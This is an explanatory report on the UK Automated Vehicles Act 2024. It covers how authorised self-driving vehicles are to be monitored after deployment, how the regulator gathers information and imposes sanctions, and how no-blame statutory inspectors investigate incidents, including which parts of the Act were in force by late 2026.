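# Automated Vehicles Act 2024: monitoring vehicles in use and investigating incidents

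## What the Act oversees after authorisation, and how much is in force

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will govern self-driving vehicles on the roads of Great Britain. It lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle to drive itself in stated places and circumstances, and makes a company, instead of a human driver, answerable for how the vehicle drives. After authorisation, a regulator will check that vehicles in use stay safe and lawful, and will be able to penalise the companies responsible for them. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find out why they happened. The Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, but ministers have so far brought only a small part of it into force. As of December 2026, no vehicle is authorised under it, and the self-driving cars being tested in London run under older rules.

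### What an authorisation covers

Authorisation depends on the self-driving test in section 1. A vehicle satisfies the test if its designers, or whoever adapted it, intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". A traffic infraction is something a vehicle does while driving itself, such as running a red light, that would be an offence or attract a penalty charge if a human were driving. Neither standard requires perfection, so a vehicle could commit an occasional infraction and still pass.

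A car might satisfy the self-driving test on a dry motorway and fail it on a country lane in fog, so an authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which each self-driving feature may operate. An authorisation can cover a single vehicle or a whole type. It also assigns each feature to one of two modes. In the first, the feature needs a user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving while the feature is on. The vehicle may issue a "transition demand", a warning to take over within a set time, and it must deal safely with a person who fails to respond. In the second mode, no-user-in-charge (NUIC), the vehicle can travel with only passengers or with nobody on board.

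Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test. The ASDE must be of good repute, financially sound and competent for the task. On NUIC journeys, a licensed NUIC operator is also responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the road. The Act calls both companies regulated bodies. One firm may well hold both roles, and the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) commits the government to designing an integrated scheme for that case.

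### Why approval is not enough

Officials authorise a vehicle as it is when they examine it, but the vehicle will change afterwards. A developer can change how a whole fleet drives overnight by sending it new software. Parliament has adjusted older law with this in mind. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and its software, and the law on vehicle parts has treated installing software as fitting a part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Hardware also changes over time. The Institute of the Motor Industry, a professional body, complained that the government's draft safety principles leave out the competence of the technicians who repair and recalibrate these vehicles (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*).

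With an ordinary car, the main check on bad driving is the prospect of prosecuting the driver. Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely removes that prospect for a user-in-charge, who will not be criminally liable for the way the vehicle drives itself, though defendants must prove they are entitled to this protection. On a no-user-in-charge (NUIC) journey, there may be no human to prosecute. If nobody supervised the companies after authorisation, a vehicle that repeatedly broke the law might face less scrutiny than a careless motorist does now.

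Evidence gathered before launch also has limits. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation paper on the safety principles, cites research by the American operator Waymo, which found that its driverless vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among drivers overall. These are strong results, but they concern one company on American roads. The department cautions that results may differ for other operators and for future deployments in the UK, so finding out how a British fleet performs requires continued measurement.

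### The Law Commissions' review and the two systems

Most of the Act's design comes from a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which ended in a joint report in January 2022. The Commissions wanted a regulator with continuing responsibility for vehicles in use, which could compare their safety with that of human drivers and impose a range of regulatory sanctions on the companies behind them. They also recommended that the government publish a safety standard. According to the Department for Transport's summary, this standard would inform authorisation, in-use regulation and operator licensing, and would give the regulator a basis for acting when performance fell below an acceptable threshold. During the review, the Commissions also proposed that a specialist unit examine the most serious or complex collisions and recommend improvements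 without allocating blame.

Parliament adopted nearly all of this. The law firm Freshfields called the Bill uncontroversial in *Automated Vehicles Bill passes through UK Parliament* and noted that it largely followed the Commissions' recommendations. The Act creates a duty to publish safety principles, requires the Secretary of State to assess the fleet's performance every year, and provides for sanctions and inspectors. It gives the powers for in-use regulation to the Secretary of State and does not create a new agency. The agencies likely to exercise these powers are the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle designs.

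The Act sets up two systems with different purposes. The in-use regulator can demand information from an ASDE or NUIC operator and can punish it, with measures that range from compliance notices and fines to withdrawal of the authorisation or licence. The statutory inspectors cannot punish anyone, and their role is modelled on the no-blame work of the UK's existing investigators of air, rail and marine accidents. In Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill (Second sitting)* (2024), the minister Anthony Browne told MPs that the Secretary of State would have to appoint at least one inspector to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from self-driving vehicles. Both systems could apply to the same crash, with the regulator examining whether a company broke a requirement while the inspectors look for the cause.

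### The Statement of Safety Principles

Authorisation and the annual assessment both refer to the Statement of Safety Principles. Under section 2, ministers must frame it with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would have been without them. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the first version, so the scheme of oversight cannot start before then.

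How high to set the safety standard has been contentious from the start. The Law Commissions consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents were divided, and the Commissions left the choice to ministers. When the last government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

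The draft that the Department for Transport published on 17 June 2026 sets the standard at the statutory minimum, which is equivalence with careful and competent drivers. The department reasons that the average driver falls short of this level, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so a fleet that matches careful drivers will make the roads safer. The department also says that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a higher one would go beyond the planned United Nations regulation on automated driving and delay the benefits. Some respondents thought the standard unambitious for machines that do not get tired, and some expected it to weaken public acceptance.

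How the department would apply the standard matters more for oversight. The draft describes behaviours, not crash rates: controlling the vehicle, perceiving hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, adapting to road conditions, keeping within the limits of the authorisation and allowing for the particular features of the territory. Behaviours are attractive because examiners can test them before launch, but good behaviour in a test is only indirect evidence that the roads will be safer overall. The department is in effect assuming that it will lead to safer roads, and the annual assessment will be the main check on that assumption. The department also suggests that the in-use regulator might take the principles into account when deciding whether to investigate an incident or issue a sanction, although their formal purpose is narrower. The principles do not cover the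 handover of control to a user-in-charge, which the department has left to other rules.

### What is in force

Section 99 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 brought only Part 7, the general provisions, into force on the day of Royal Assent. The Secretary of State sets the start dates for everything else by regulations, and different provisions can start on different days. The two sets of regulations made so far, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2025 and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026, do not bring the provisions on the regulator or the inspectors into force.

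| Part of the Act | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authorisation, operator licensing, in-use regulation | Not in force |
| 2 | Criminal liability | Sections 55 and 56 (tampering and vehicle parts) in force since 1 January 2026; the rest not in force |
| 3 | Police powers and statutory inspectors | Not in force |
| 4 | Marketing restrictions | Regulations due to take effect on 7 January 2027 |
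| 5 | Permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| 6 | Changes to existing regimes | Section 93 (information about traffic rules) in force since 15 May 2026 |
| 7 | General provisions | In force since 20 May 2024 |

Even a commencement order for Part 1 would not be enough, because the Act leaves much of the detail to further regulations. For example, the data an ASDE must collect will depend on authorisation requirements that ministers have yet to make. The government's main step towards those rules was a call for evidence, which ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026 and contained no settled proposals. It covered authorisation, licensing, data collection, in-use regulation, monetary penalties and incident investigation. The government had not yet published a response by 28 July 2026, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's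 Self-Driving Regime*.

The later consultation, on the Statement of Safety Principles, closed on 9 September 2026, and the statement was still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles in Westminster Hall on 25 November. Salisbury reported that the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed in the debate that the in-use framework would include ongoing monitoring. This restated existing policy and added no date. PACTS, a transport safety body that advises Parliament, lists the remaining steps as a consultation on the main regulations, the final safety principles, and then two statutory instruments, one for the main scheme and one for monetary penalties.

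The timetable has slipped once. When the Act passed, the expectation was that self-driving vehicles could be on the roads by 2026 (Wood, 2024, *Self-driving vehicles expected on UK roads by 2026 following new legislation*). By December 2025, the minister Simon Lightwood was describing full implementation as "on-track" for the second half of 2027 (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Driverless Vehicles*). The official target had not changed by 17 June 2026, when a ministerial letter put the full framework at late 2027 (summarised in Beyond the Vote, 2026, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport*). A consultation and two votes in Parliament must still take place before then, which leaves little time to spare.

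### Trials and passenger permits in the meantime

Self-driving cars are already on British roads, under arrangements that do not depend on authorisation. O'Malley (2026) writes in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* that Waymo, Wayve and Baidu were all testing in London in October 2026, and that Wayve had begun carrying paying or invited members of the public the month before, with a safety driver on board.

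In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026), the journalist Christian Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic, counted only a couple of dozen test vehicles and described one stuck in a single-lane street, unable to determine whether a car that was parking blocked its way. Because a safety driver watches the road and is ready to intervene, these cars are not travelling "autonomously" in the Act's sense. The safety driver remains the driver in law, and the ordinary rules on driving offences apply.

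Services without a safety driver also need a permit under Part 5. The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026 took effect on 15 May 2026 and let operators apply for permits to run services that resemble taxis, private hire cars or buses. Applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later, and in July Simmons & Simmons expected the first passenger services before the end of the year. The firm says the permits are for authorised vehicles, but no vehicle can yet obtain an authorisation, so each pilot vehicle needs a vehicle special order instead. The two agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for human candidates to judge those applications.

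A permit can last up to five years, though the first pilot permits will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on the government's consultation response. Operators also need consent from the relevant local licensing or transport authority. This consent is a subject of political debate in London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) has a long chapter on the criteria for giving it, including road danger, accessibility and how the vehicles interact with the emergency services.

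Under section 87, a permit must require its holder to publish reports on the service, including the steps it takes to safeguard passengers and to meet the needs of older and disabled people. Part 5 also allows for rules on collecting and sharing information. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads, Department for Transport* (2026) notes that the final regulations widened what can be shared with emergency responders beyond safety information. The reporting conditions will produce some of the first British evidence on driverless services, but enforcement is weaker than under the full scheme. Digital Policy Alert's entry on Part 5 and section 93 confirms that ministers have not commenced section 84, which provides for civil sanctions against operators who breach the permit rules. There is also no statutory inspector yet, so the police handle a collision during a pilot as they would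 any other.

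## How the regulator monitors vehicles and obtains information

Once Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is in force, the in-use regulator will get most of its information about a vehicle from the company responsible for it. Police forces and councils will supply some of the rest. If the regulator doubts what it has received, it will be able to demand documents, question staff and ask a court for a search warrant.

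### Routine reports and confidentiality

Section 14 lets ministers make collecting and sharing data a condition of holding an authorisation or an operator's licence, but it does not specify which data. Companies may have to share data with the Secretary of State, other public authorities or private businesses such as insurers, and the regulations must state the purpose in each case. The Department for Transport gives the example of anonymised data for national safety statistics. It expects companies to include traffic infractions in their regular reports and to nominate a senior person responsible for the accuracy of their safety information.

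Under section 40, ministers may require police chiefs, highway authorities, Transport for London and local councils to report incidents to the Secretary of State. These bodies need only report what they learn in their ordinary work, such as when a council's cameras record a driverless car in a bus lane, and do not have to look for incidents. The department also mentions complaints from the public and notifications from vehicle owners as possible sources of information. On a journey with no user-in-charge, it would expect the NUIC operator to notify the regulator of any incident.

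Under section 42, anyone who receives this information commits an offence if they disclose it or use it for a new purpose, unless regulations or another enactment allow this. The maximum penalty is a fine. A recipient has a defence if the company consented or the recipient reasonably believed the disclosure was lawful. Even a permitted disclosure must not harm anyone's commercial interests, unless the permission expressly covers such harm or the person disclosing reasonably thinks it necessary for the purpose.

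### The annual report

Section 38 requires the Secretary of State to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles, including how far it is consistent with the Statement of Safety Principles, and to publish conclusions for each 12-month period. The first period begins with the month in which the first authorisation takes effect. If that were November 2027, the period would end in October 2028 and the first report would follow. The duty is to publish conclusions, so a report without mileage, collision counts or company names could satisfy it.

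The Law Commissions had been more specific about method. According to *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), the Commissions wanted the regulator to explore a range of safety measures and to have powers to collect the data it needed to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. Section 38 does not mention that comparison, which comes in only through the standard in the safety principles.

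The comparison will be hard because there is so little data on human drivers. Perren and colleagues, writing for the department about driverless pods and shuttles travelling at up to 20 mph, suggested using professional fleets as the benchmark. Some of these fleets already report collisions and near misses under schemes such as the Fleet Operator Recognition Scheme. This seems a sensible benchmark for driverless taxis, which would replace professional drivers.

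A small fleet will also have too few serious crashes in its first year to reveal much, so the regulator may need to measure warning signs as well. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two such measures to a UN working group, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The test used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The records came from human drivers, and software may make different mistakes.

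### Vehicle recorders and the UN regulation

Two recorders in the vehicle will provide much of the evidence. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs when the self-driving system was switched on and off. The event data recorder (EDR) captures further data if the vehicle is in an incident. The DSSAD log is particularly important legally because a vehicle can commit a traffic infraction only while its self-driving feature is engaged.

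The detailed specification comes from international rules that Britain helped to draft. As part of the UK's contribution, Chen and Hynd (2025) advised on what the DSSAD should record in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026), a law firm's summary of a closely related UN text, describes a tamper-protected recorder. Investigators must be able to extract its data in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret it.

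The main text for Britain is UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, which is not yet law. The UN's vehicle regulation forum approved it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties objected within six months. That period runs until the end of January 2027.

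The regulation requires manufacturers to monitor performance continuously and report on it after deployment (UN News, 2026). The department's account, written during the negotiations, lists three kinds of report: initial notifications, short-term reports and periodic reports. In the UK, manufacturers would send these to the Vehicle Certification Agency. An annex lists the occurrences manufacturers must report in each kind.

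Perren and colleagues had proposed dividing reports by urgency in a similar way. A manufacturer would immediately report any collision that caused injury and any event that undermined its original safety case. It would report everything else periodically so that the regulator could look for trends. In the United States, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, now requires reports of the most severe crashes within five days and monthly reports of less severe ones.

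How to classify a collision has been disputed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* records a proposal to stop listing "collision" as an example of a system failing to meet its requirements, on the grounds that other road users cause some collisions and nobody could avoid others. The point about fault is fair, but the change would leave the manufacturer to judge first whether a collision was such a failure.

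The reporting rules may soon change again. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments on monitoring and reporting. The UK has raised questions about what a vehicle should record and report after a fault or collision forces it into a safe fallback state.

### Investigating an incident

Section 39 requires the Secretary of State to have arrangements for identifying "relevant incidents", enquiring into their causes and deciding whether to use enforcement powers. A relevant incident under this section involves an authorised vehicle on a road or in another public place, and gives reason to ask whether an enforcement power has become available. It need not involve a crash. The department's examples include speeding, a collision with a railway bridge, a vehicle fire and a passenger badly hurt by a fall inside a bus. The department does not expect to investigate every case, and would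 consider the harm done and the future risk.

The regulator can ask for information informally, and the department hopes that companies will cooperate. If they do not, the Secretary of State can issue an information notice under section 17 to require documents, data in a new format or a person's attendance. An interview notice under section 18 requires the company to provide someone to answer questions. Either notice can be used for the purposes in section 16, such as checking compliance, finding out why a vehicle committed an infraction, testing whether it still satisfies the self-driving test, or helping a similar regulator abroad.

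A notice can name any current or former paid worker, even one with no other connection to the UK, and the person can attend by video link. This matters because many of the engineers who understand these systems work overseas. The company complies if it takes all reasonable steps to get the person to attend. Prosecutors generally cannot use people's answers against them in criminal proceedings, but they can if the charge is lying to or obstructing the regulator.

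### Offences and personal liability

Ignoring a notice, or answering one falsely, is an offence under section 20. Section 24 applies even when the regulator has issued no notice. A company commits an offence if it gives the Secretary of State false or misleading information relevant to the safety of its automated vehicles, or if it fails to supply safety information that the rules require. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The section also covers companies still applying for authorisation or a licence. Prosecutors need not prove intent to deceive, but a company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

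The aggravated offence in section 25 requires that the false or missing information concealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, that a vehicle using the same feature was later in an incident of that kind, and that someone died or was seriously injured as a result.

| Offence | Maximum penalty on indictment |
|---|---|
| Breaching an information or interview notice (section 20) | 2 years in prison, a fine or both |
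| False or withheld safety information (section 24) | 5 years in prison, a fine or both |
| The same, followed by death or serious injury (section 25) | 14 years in prison, a fine or both |
| Obstructing a search (section 30) | 2 years in prison, a fine or both |
| Unauthorised disclosure (section 42) | A fine |

Only individuals can go to prison, so the rules on personal liability matter. Under section 26, the nominated individual is guilty of the company's offence under section 20 or 24 unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. Under section 27, a senior manager is guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it. Section 25 builds on a section 24 offence, so individuals convicted by either route could apparently also face the 14-year maximum.

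A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why withheld information matters. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not point it out to officials they met that day, and the company omitted it from its first written reports to the federal regulator. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, and in November 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

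Regulators most needed to know about the dragging, because any other car with the same software might have done the same thing. A misleading report of this sort could be an offence under section 24 of the British Act. Section 25 would not cover the pedestrian's own injuries, since the concealment came after them, but it could apply if another car later dragged someone in the same way.

### Search warrants

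A justice of the peace, or a sheriff in Scotland, can issue a warrant to search premises that a regulated body uses. The Secretary of State must show that the body has ignored a notice or would probably ignore one, that a notice has not produced the information, or that the matter is too urgent to wait. The searchers may use reasonable force and operate computers, but they may remove an item only if copying or recording it would not be enough. A constable must accompany them until they have secured entry. The warrant lasts one month and normally allows a single visit.

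Searchers who enter a building may still not get the data they need. The department's call for evidence notes that companies may keep data on third-party cloud storage, and that encryption keys and proprietary software may obstruct access. Section 29 allows searchers to demand help from anyone on the premises, but this is of little use if the people who hold the encryption keys work elsewhere.

### Sanctions and the penalty cap

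The Department for Transport says the regulator will try advice, warnings and discussion first. If these fail or are plainly inadequate, it can issue a compliance notice ordering the company to put something right, a redress notice ordering it to remedy loss or inconvenience to road users, or a monetary penalty notice. It can also vary, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation under section 8. The choice will depend on the seriousness and cause of the incident, whether it has happened before, and the company's record.

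The legal threshold for the toughest of these measures is low. The regulator can withdraw an authorisation over a single traffic infraction, even though the self-driving test allows for an occasional one. It can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while it investigates. Companies will rely on the regulator's restraint and on their rights of appeal. A suspension may affect every vehicle of a type, since one authorisation can cover them all. Varying the authorisation to exclude certain roads or weather would often address the problem with less disruption.

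Ministers have not yet set the maximum monetary penalty, which section 36 requires them to do by regulations. The call for evidence gave three models from other industries:

- a share of turnover, such as the 10% maximum in the Gas Act 1986
- a fixed sum, such as the £2 million maximum in the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006
- whichever is higher of the two, as in the Data Protection Act 2018, where the maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover

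For a fixed cap, it asked respondents to choose a band, from "up to £10m" to "greater than £25m". It also asked about a separate limit on the daily penalties that can build up while a breach continues.

The definition of turnover may matter more than the percentage. A foreign company launching a small British service might have almost no UK turnover in its first years, so a penalty based on that turnover would be too small to deter it. The Act allows the regulations to count the turnover of connected companies, which would include a wealthy parent company.

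### An example: running a red light

Perren and colleagues recommended extra ways to detect infractions because vehicles will not capture every event themselves. Suppose a driverless taxi passes a red light late at night and hits nothing. If it detected the red light but braked too late, its own data should show the infraction. If it wrongly classified the light as green, its records may show a lawful crossing, and the regulator might hear of the event only from a traffic camera or a complaint. The department has asked how a company might tell that its vehicle has committed an infraction.

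The regulator would next check the DSSAD log to see whether the self-driving feature was engaged. If it was, the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction. The regulator would then ask the ASDE for the sensor data and software version, using an information notice if necessary. It would have to gather this evidence itself even if statutory inspectors were investigating the same event, because the department plans to keep the inspectors' evidence from the regulator.

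If a recent update had caused the vehicles to misread signals partly hidden by roadworks, the whole fleet would have the fault. The regulator could temporarily vary the authorisation to keep the vehicles away from roadworks, and issue a compliance notice requiring a correction by a set date. A cyclist who had swerved and damaged their bicycle might receive compensation through a redress notice. A monetary penalty would be more likely if the ASDE had known of the fault and delayed fixing it. If it had hidden earlier cases from the regulator, it could be prosecuted.

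### Self-reporting and public data

The system's main weakness is that companies detect, classify and report most of their own failures. The threat of prison makes deliberate concealment risky, but it does little about events a company never noticed or honestly misclassified. Reports from police and councils provide an independent check, mainly on events somebody saw. The regulator will probably learn of near misses on an empty street only if the company looks for them.

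Companies have good reason to want limits on reporting. One collision could lead to a report to the Vehicle Certification Agency under the UN regulation, a second to the in-use regulator, and further requests from the police and insurers. The department accepts that it needs to streamline this. American experience also supports limits. After reviewing reports and public comments, NHTSA removed duplicate requirements and set a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes. A threshold does mean that the regulator sees fewer of the minor crashes that might warn of something worse. The industry does not seem to oppose monitoring itself. ITS UK, a transport technology body, called the draft safety principles a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

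The argument for publishing the data is that outsiders could then check the government's conclusions. Perren and colleagues observed in 2022 that developers already collected performance data to improve their systems but had no duty to share it, although it was vital for compliance, learning from mistakes and public confidence. Collision counts would need to be published with mileage so that outsiders could calculate crash rates. Without local figures, local authorities will struggle to apply the London Assembly Transport Committee's road-danger criterion.

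However, publishing detailed mileage could reveal a company's commercial plans, and early figures from a small fleet could mislead because one bad crash would greatly change the rate. Publishing figures in broad bands, or after a delay, would address much of that concern. Ministers could authorise publication through regulations under section 42, but they have not decided whether mileage and collision data will be public.

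## How statutory inspectors investigate an incident

Part 3, Chapter 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for no-blame investigations, which look for the cause of an incident so that others can prevent future ones. They are separate from the regulator's enquiries, which can end in a fine or the loss of an authorisation and so give a company reason to be guarded in what it tells the regulator. None of the Chapter is in force, and ministers have not yet made the regulations that would supply much of its detail.

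### Appointment and purpose

Section 60 requires the Secretary of State to appoint at least one inspector, who must be a civil servant. The Secretary of State decides the terms of the job, can place inspectors under the direction of a more senior inspector, and can make regulations on how they carry out their functions. Under section 61, the inspectors' main purpose is to identify, better understand and reduce the risks of harm from authorised automated vehicles on British roads. Establishing blame or liability for a particular incident is "no part of that purpose".

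The Department for Transport says that inspectors will act independently of government. Chapter 2 does not guarantee this, and the department intends to secure it through regulations. Independence matters because inspectors may have to criticise the department. For example, a crash might expose a weakness in the authorisation process. The inspector, a civil servant on terms set by the Secretary of State, would then be reporting to the Secretary of State about a decision made in the minister's own name.

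### Which incidents inspectors can investigate

Under section 62, an inspector "may" investigate a relevant incident, so inspectors have no duty to investigate, however serious the crash. The department expects inspectors to choose cases from reports of recent incidents. They may also analyse data from many incidents to look for recurring faults.

For the inspectors, a relevant incident is one that happens on a road in Great Britain, arises from the presence of an authorised automated vehicle on that road, and causes or could cause damage to a person or property. An incident off the road also counts if it involves such a vehicle and either would have qualified on a road or could lead to an incident that qualifies. A collision in a private depot therefore counts, and a braking fault found in a workshop probably does too.

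Inspectors can investigate near misses, even if the automated vehicle was not at fault or did not touch anything. If a driverless car stopped for no reason and a bus swerved to avoid it, an inspector could investigate. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard evidence of risk from vehicles that hesitate or make unexpected manoeuvres, and of "disjointed interactions" with the emergency services. Many such events would never appear in collision statistics.

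The definition also covers vehicles that have lost their authorisation, so inspectors can still investigate incidents involving them. It includes an authorised car that a person is driving with the self-driving feature off. Ministers can exclude kinds of incident from the definition, and the department gives terrorism as a possible exclusion.

The regulator's "relevant incident", in section 39, depends on possible enforcement and not on harm.

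| | Section 39 (regulator) | Section 62 (inspectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A road or other public place | Anywhere in Great Britain |
| What makes an incident relevant | A reason to ask whether an enforcement power has become available | Actual or potential damage to a person or property |
| Response | The Secretary of State must have arrangements to identify such incidents and enquire into them | An inspector may investigate |

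A driverless car that strays into an empty bus lane would interest the regulator but probably not an inspector. If a pedestrian ran in front of a car that was driving lawfully, an inspector could look at whether the car might have braked sooner, even if the regulator had no grounds to act.

Regulations under section 71 could require chief officers of police to report incidents to inspectors, and regulations under section 70 could require companies or anyone else to send inspectors information without waiting for a demand. Chapter 2 itself does not require anyone to tell an inspector that a crash has happened.

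### Collecting evidence

The department expects an investigation to have five stages: securing the scene, gathering evidence, taking statements, analysing the evidence, and developing and implementing recommendations. It wants inspectors to rely on cooperation and use their legal powers as a last resort. It expects them to use those powers if, for example, a witness refuses to hand over critical evidence, or if neither the police nor the regulator has investigated and there is no existing evidence to draw on.

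Under section 63, an inspector who considers it necessary can require a person to provide information, items or material, or to give access to them. The power extends beyond the companies that the regulator oversees, and could reach a repair garage or a passer-by with phone footage. An inspector can also order a person not to access, disturb, move or alter something. This could presumably cover a self-driving car's software as well as its wreckage, since a remote update might overwrite the version that was running at the time of the incident. An order against changing the software of a whole fleet would be harder to justify, because it could delay a repair.

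Section 64 lets an inspector enter and search any premises, operate computers there, copy material and require people to help. An inspector can remove an item only if recording it would not be enough. An inspector can use force only if it is reasonable and a constable is present, and can never use it to make someone help.

These powers normally require a warrant from a justice of the peace, or a sheriff in Scotland. The inspector must show on oath that the search is necessary for the investigation, but need not have asked for the material first. A warrant lasts a month and covers one visit, at a reasonable hour, unless it specifies more. The inspector can act without a warrant if the matter is urgent and waiting would undermine the investigation. Section 64 lets the inspector decide whether these conditions are met and has no separate rule for homes. Inspectors must keep a written record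 of the powers they use on each visit, and the Secretary of State must arrange for information about their use to be published from time to time.

Section 65 allows an inspector at the scene to stop or redirect vehicles, riders and pedestrians, if necessary with a temporary sign that must be removed within seven days. The department gives the example of an inspector who notices a hazard to people working at the site.

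Section 66 makes it an offence to intentionally obstruct an inspector, ignore a requirement without a reasonable excuse, knowingly or recklessly give a false answer, or impersonate an inspector. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both, but disobeying a traffic direction carries only a fine.

### Inspectors and the police

Police officers will usually reach a crash first, but section 67 lets inspectors require a constable to hand over information from a police investigation and to give access to the scene and the evidence. Inspectors can also require the police to let them interview a witness before anyone else does, even if the witness is a suspect.

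This order of interviews helps a safety investigation, because people remember more soon after a crash and may say less once they have a lawyer and a criminal case to think about. It could seriously hinder the police, who would lose the suspect's first account and later interview someone who had already rehearsed the story.

A suspect who refuses to answer an inspector without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, but Chapter 2 does not itself specify whether prosecutors can use the answers. Under the Act, though, prosecutors generally cannot use what people tell the regulator against them. Ministers can make rules under section 73 on whether courts can admit information given to inspectors, and a careful solicitor would want to read those rules before a client answered questions in detail.

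Ministers can also make regulations under section 67 specifying when an inspector cannot use a power against a constable, when a constable may refuse, and when refusal is not an offence. The regulations could, for instance, give the police priority after a suspected murder. Without such regulations, an officer who insisted on interviewing a suspect first could be committing an offence under section 66.

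### Findings and recommendations

An inspector must report any findings to the Secretary of State. Under section 68, the report cannot express an opinion on blame or liability, but it can include findings from which a reader could infer blame. Without such findings, a report could hardly explain a crash, since the cause will often be something that a person or company did.

The inspectors' recommendations will not be binding. The department says they could go to manufacturers, the police or the department itself, and could concern vehicle design, operating procedures, technical standards or the law. Section 68 leaves the following matters to regulations:

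- the form of a report and the deadline for it
- when a report must, or must not, make a recommendation
- whether the people concerned can comment on a draft
- publication
- whether courts can admit a report as evidence
- how inspectors follow up their recommendations

The Act does not require anyone to publish an inspector's report. Section 72 allows inspectors to publish information about vehicle safety or their investigations, so they could choose to release their findings, but ministers can restrict that power by regulations. The department has promised "open and transparent investigations", with published reports. Other developers can learn from a crash only if they can read about it, so a duty to publish seems one of the more important things to include in the regulations.

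### The barrier between inspectors and the regulator

The department plans a "data-sharing firewall" that will prevent the regulator from requesting and obtaining evidence from the inspectors. An engineer is more likely to admit a mistake to an inspector if the regulator cannot use the admission to impose a fine. The Act creates part of this firewall and leaves the rest to regulations.

Section 73 makes it an offence for an inspector to disclose information obtained in the job, or to use it for a purpose other than the original one. The offence also covers anyone who receives the information from an inspector, except through publication. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, whereas someone who leaks information held by the regulator faces only a fine. An inspector who privately sent interview notes to the regulator would probably be committing an offence.

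However, the offence does not apply where the Act, regulations under Part 3 or "any other enactment" authorises the disclosure. If another law gave the police or a court the power to demand an inspector's files, section 73 would not block the demand. Ministers would have to make regulations disapplying that power. The regulator's own information notices are less of a risk to the files' confidentiality, since they are addressed to the companies it regulates. It is also a defence that the person who provided the information consented to its disclosure.

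| Element of the barrier | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Inspectors cannot volunteer information to the regulator | Section 73(5) of the Act |
| Nobody can use other legal powers to obtain the information | Regulations under section 73(3), not yet made |
| Inspectors may disclose information for specified purposes | Regulations under section 73(2), not yet made |
| Limits on using the information in court | Regulations under section 73(3), not yet made |
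| Rules on passing physical evidence to someone other than its owner | Regulations under section 74(6), not yet made |

Physical evidence has less protection than information. Section 74 lets an inspector keep an item for as long as the investigation needs it, and the inspector must give a receipt if the person who supplied it asks for one. The section does not make it an offence to hand a damaged sensor to the regulator, although regulations could. Regulations could also weaken the protection by allowing inspectors to keep or use items for other purposes.

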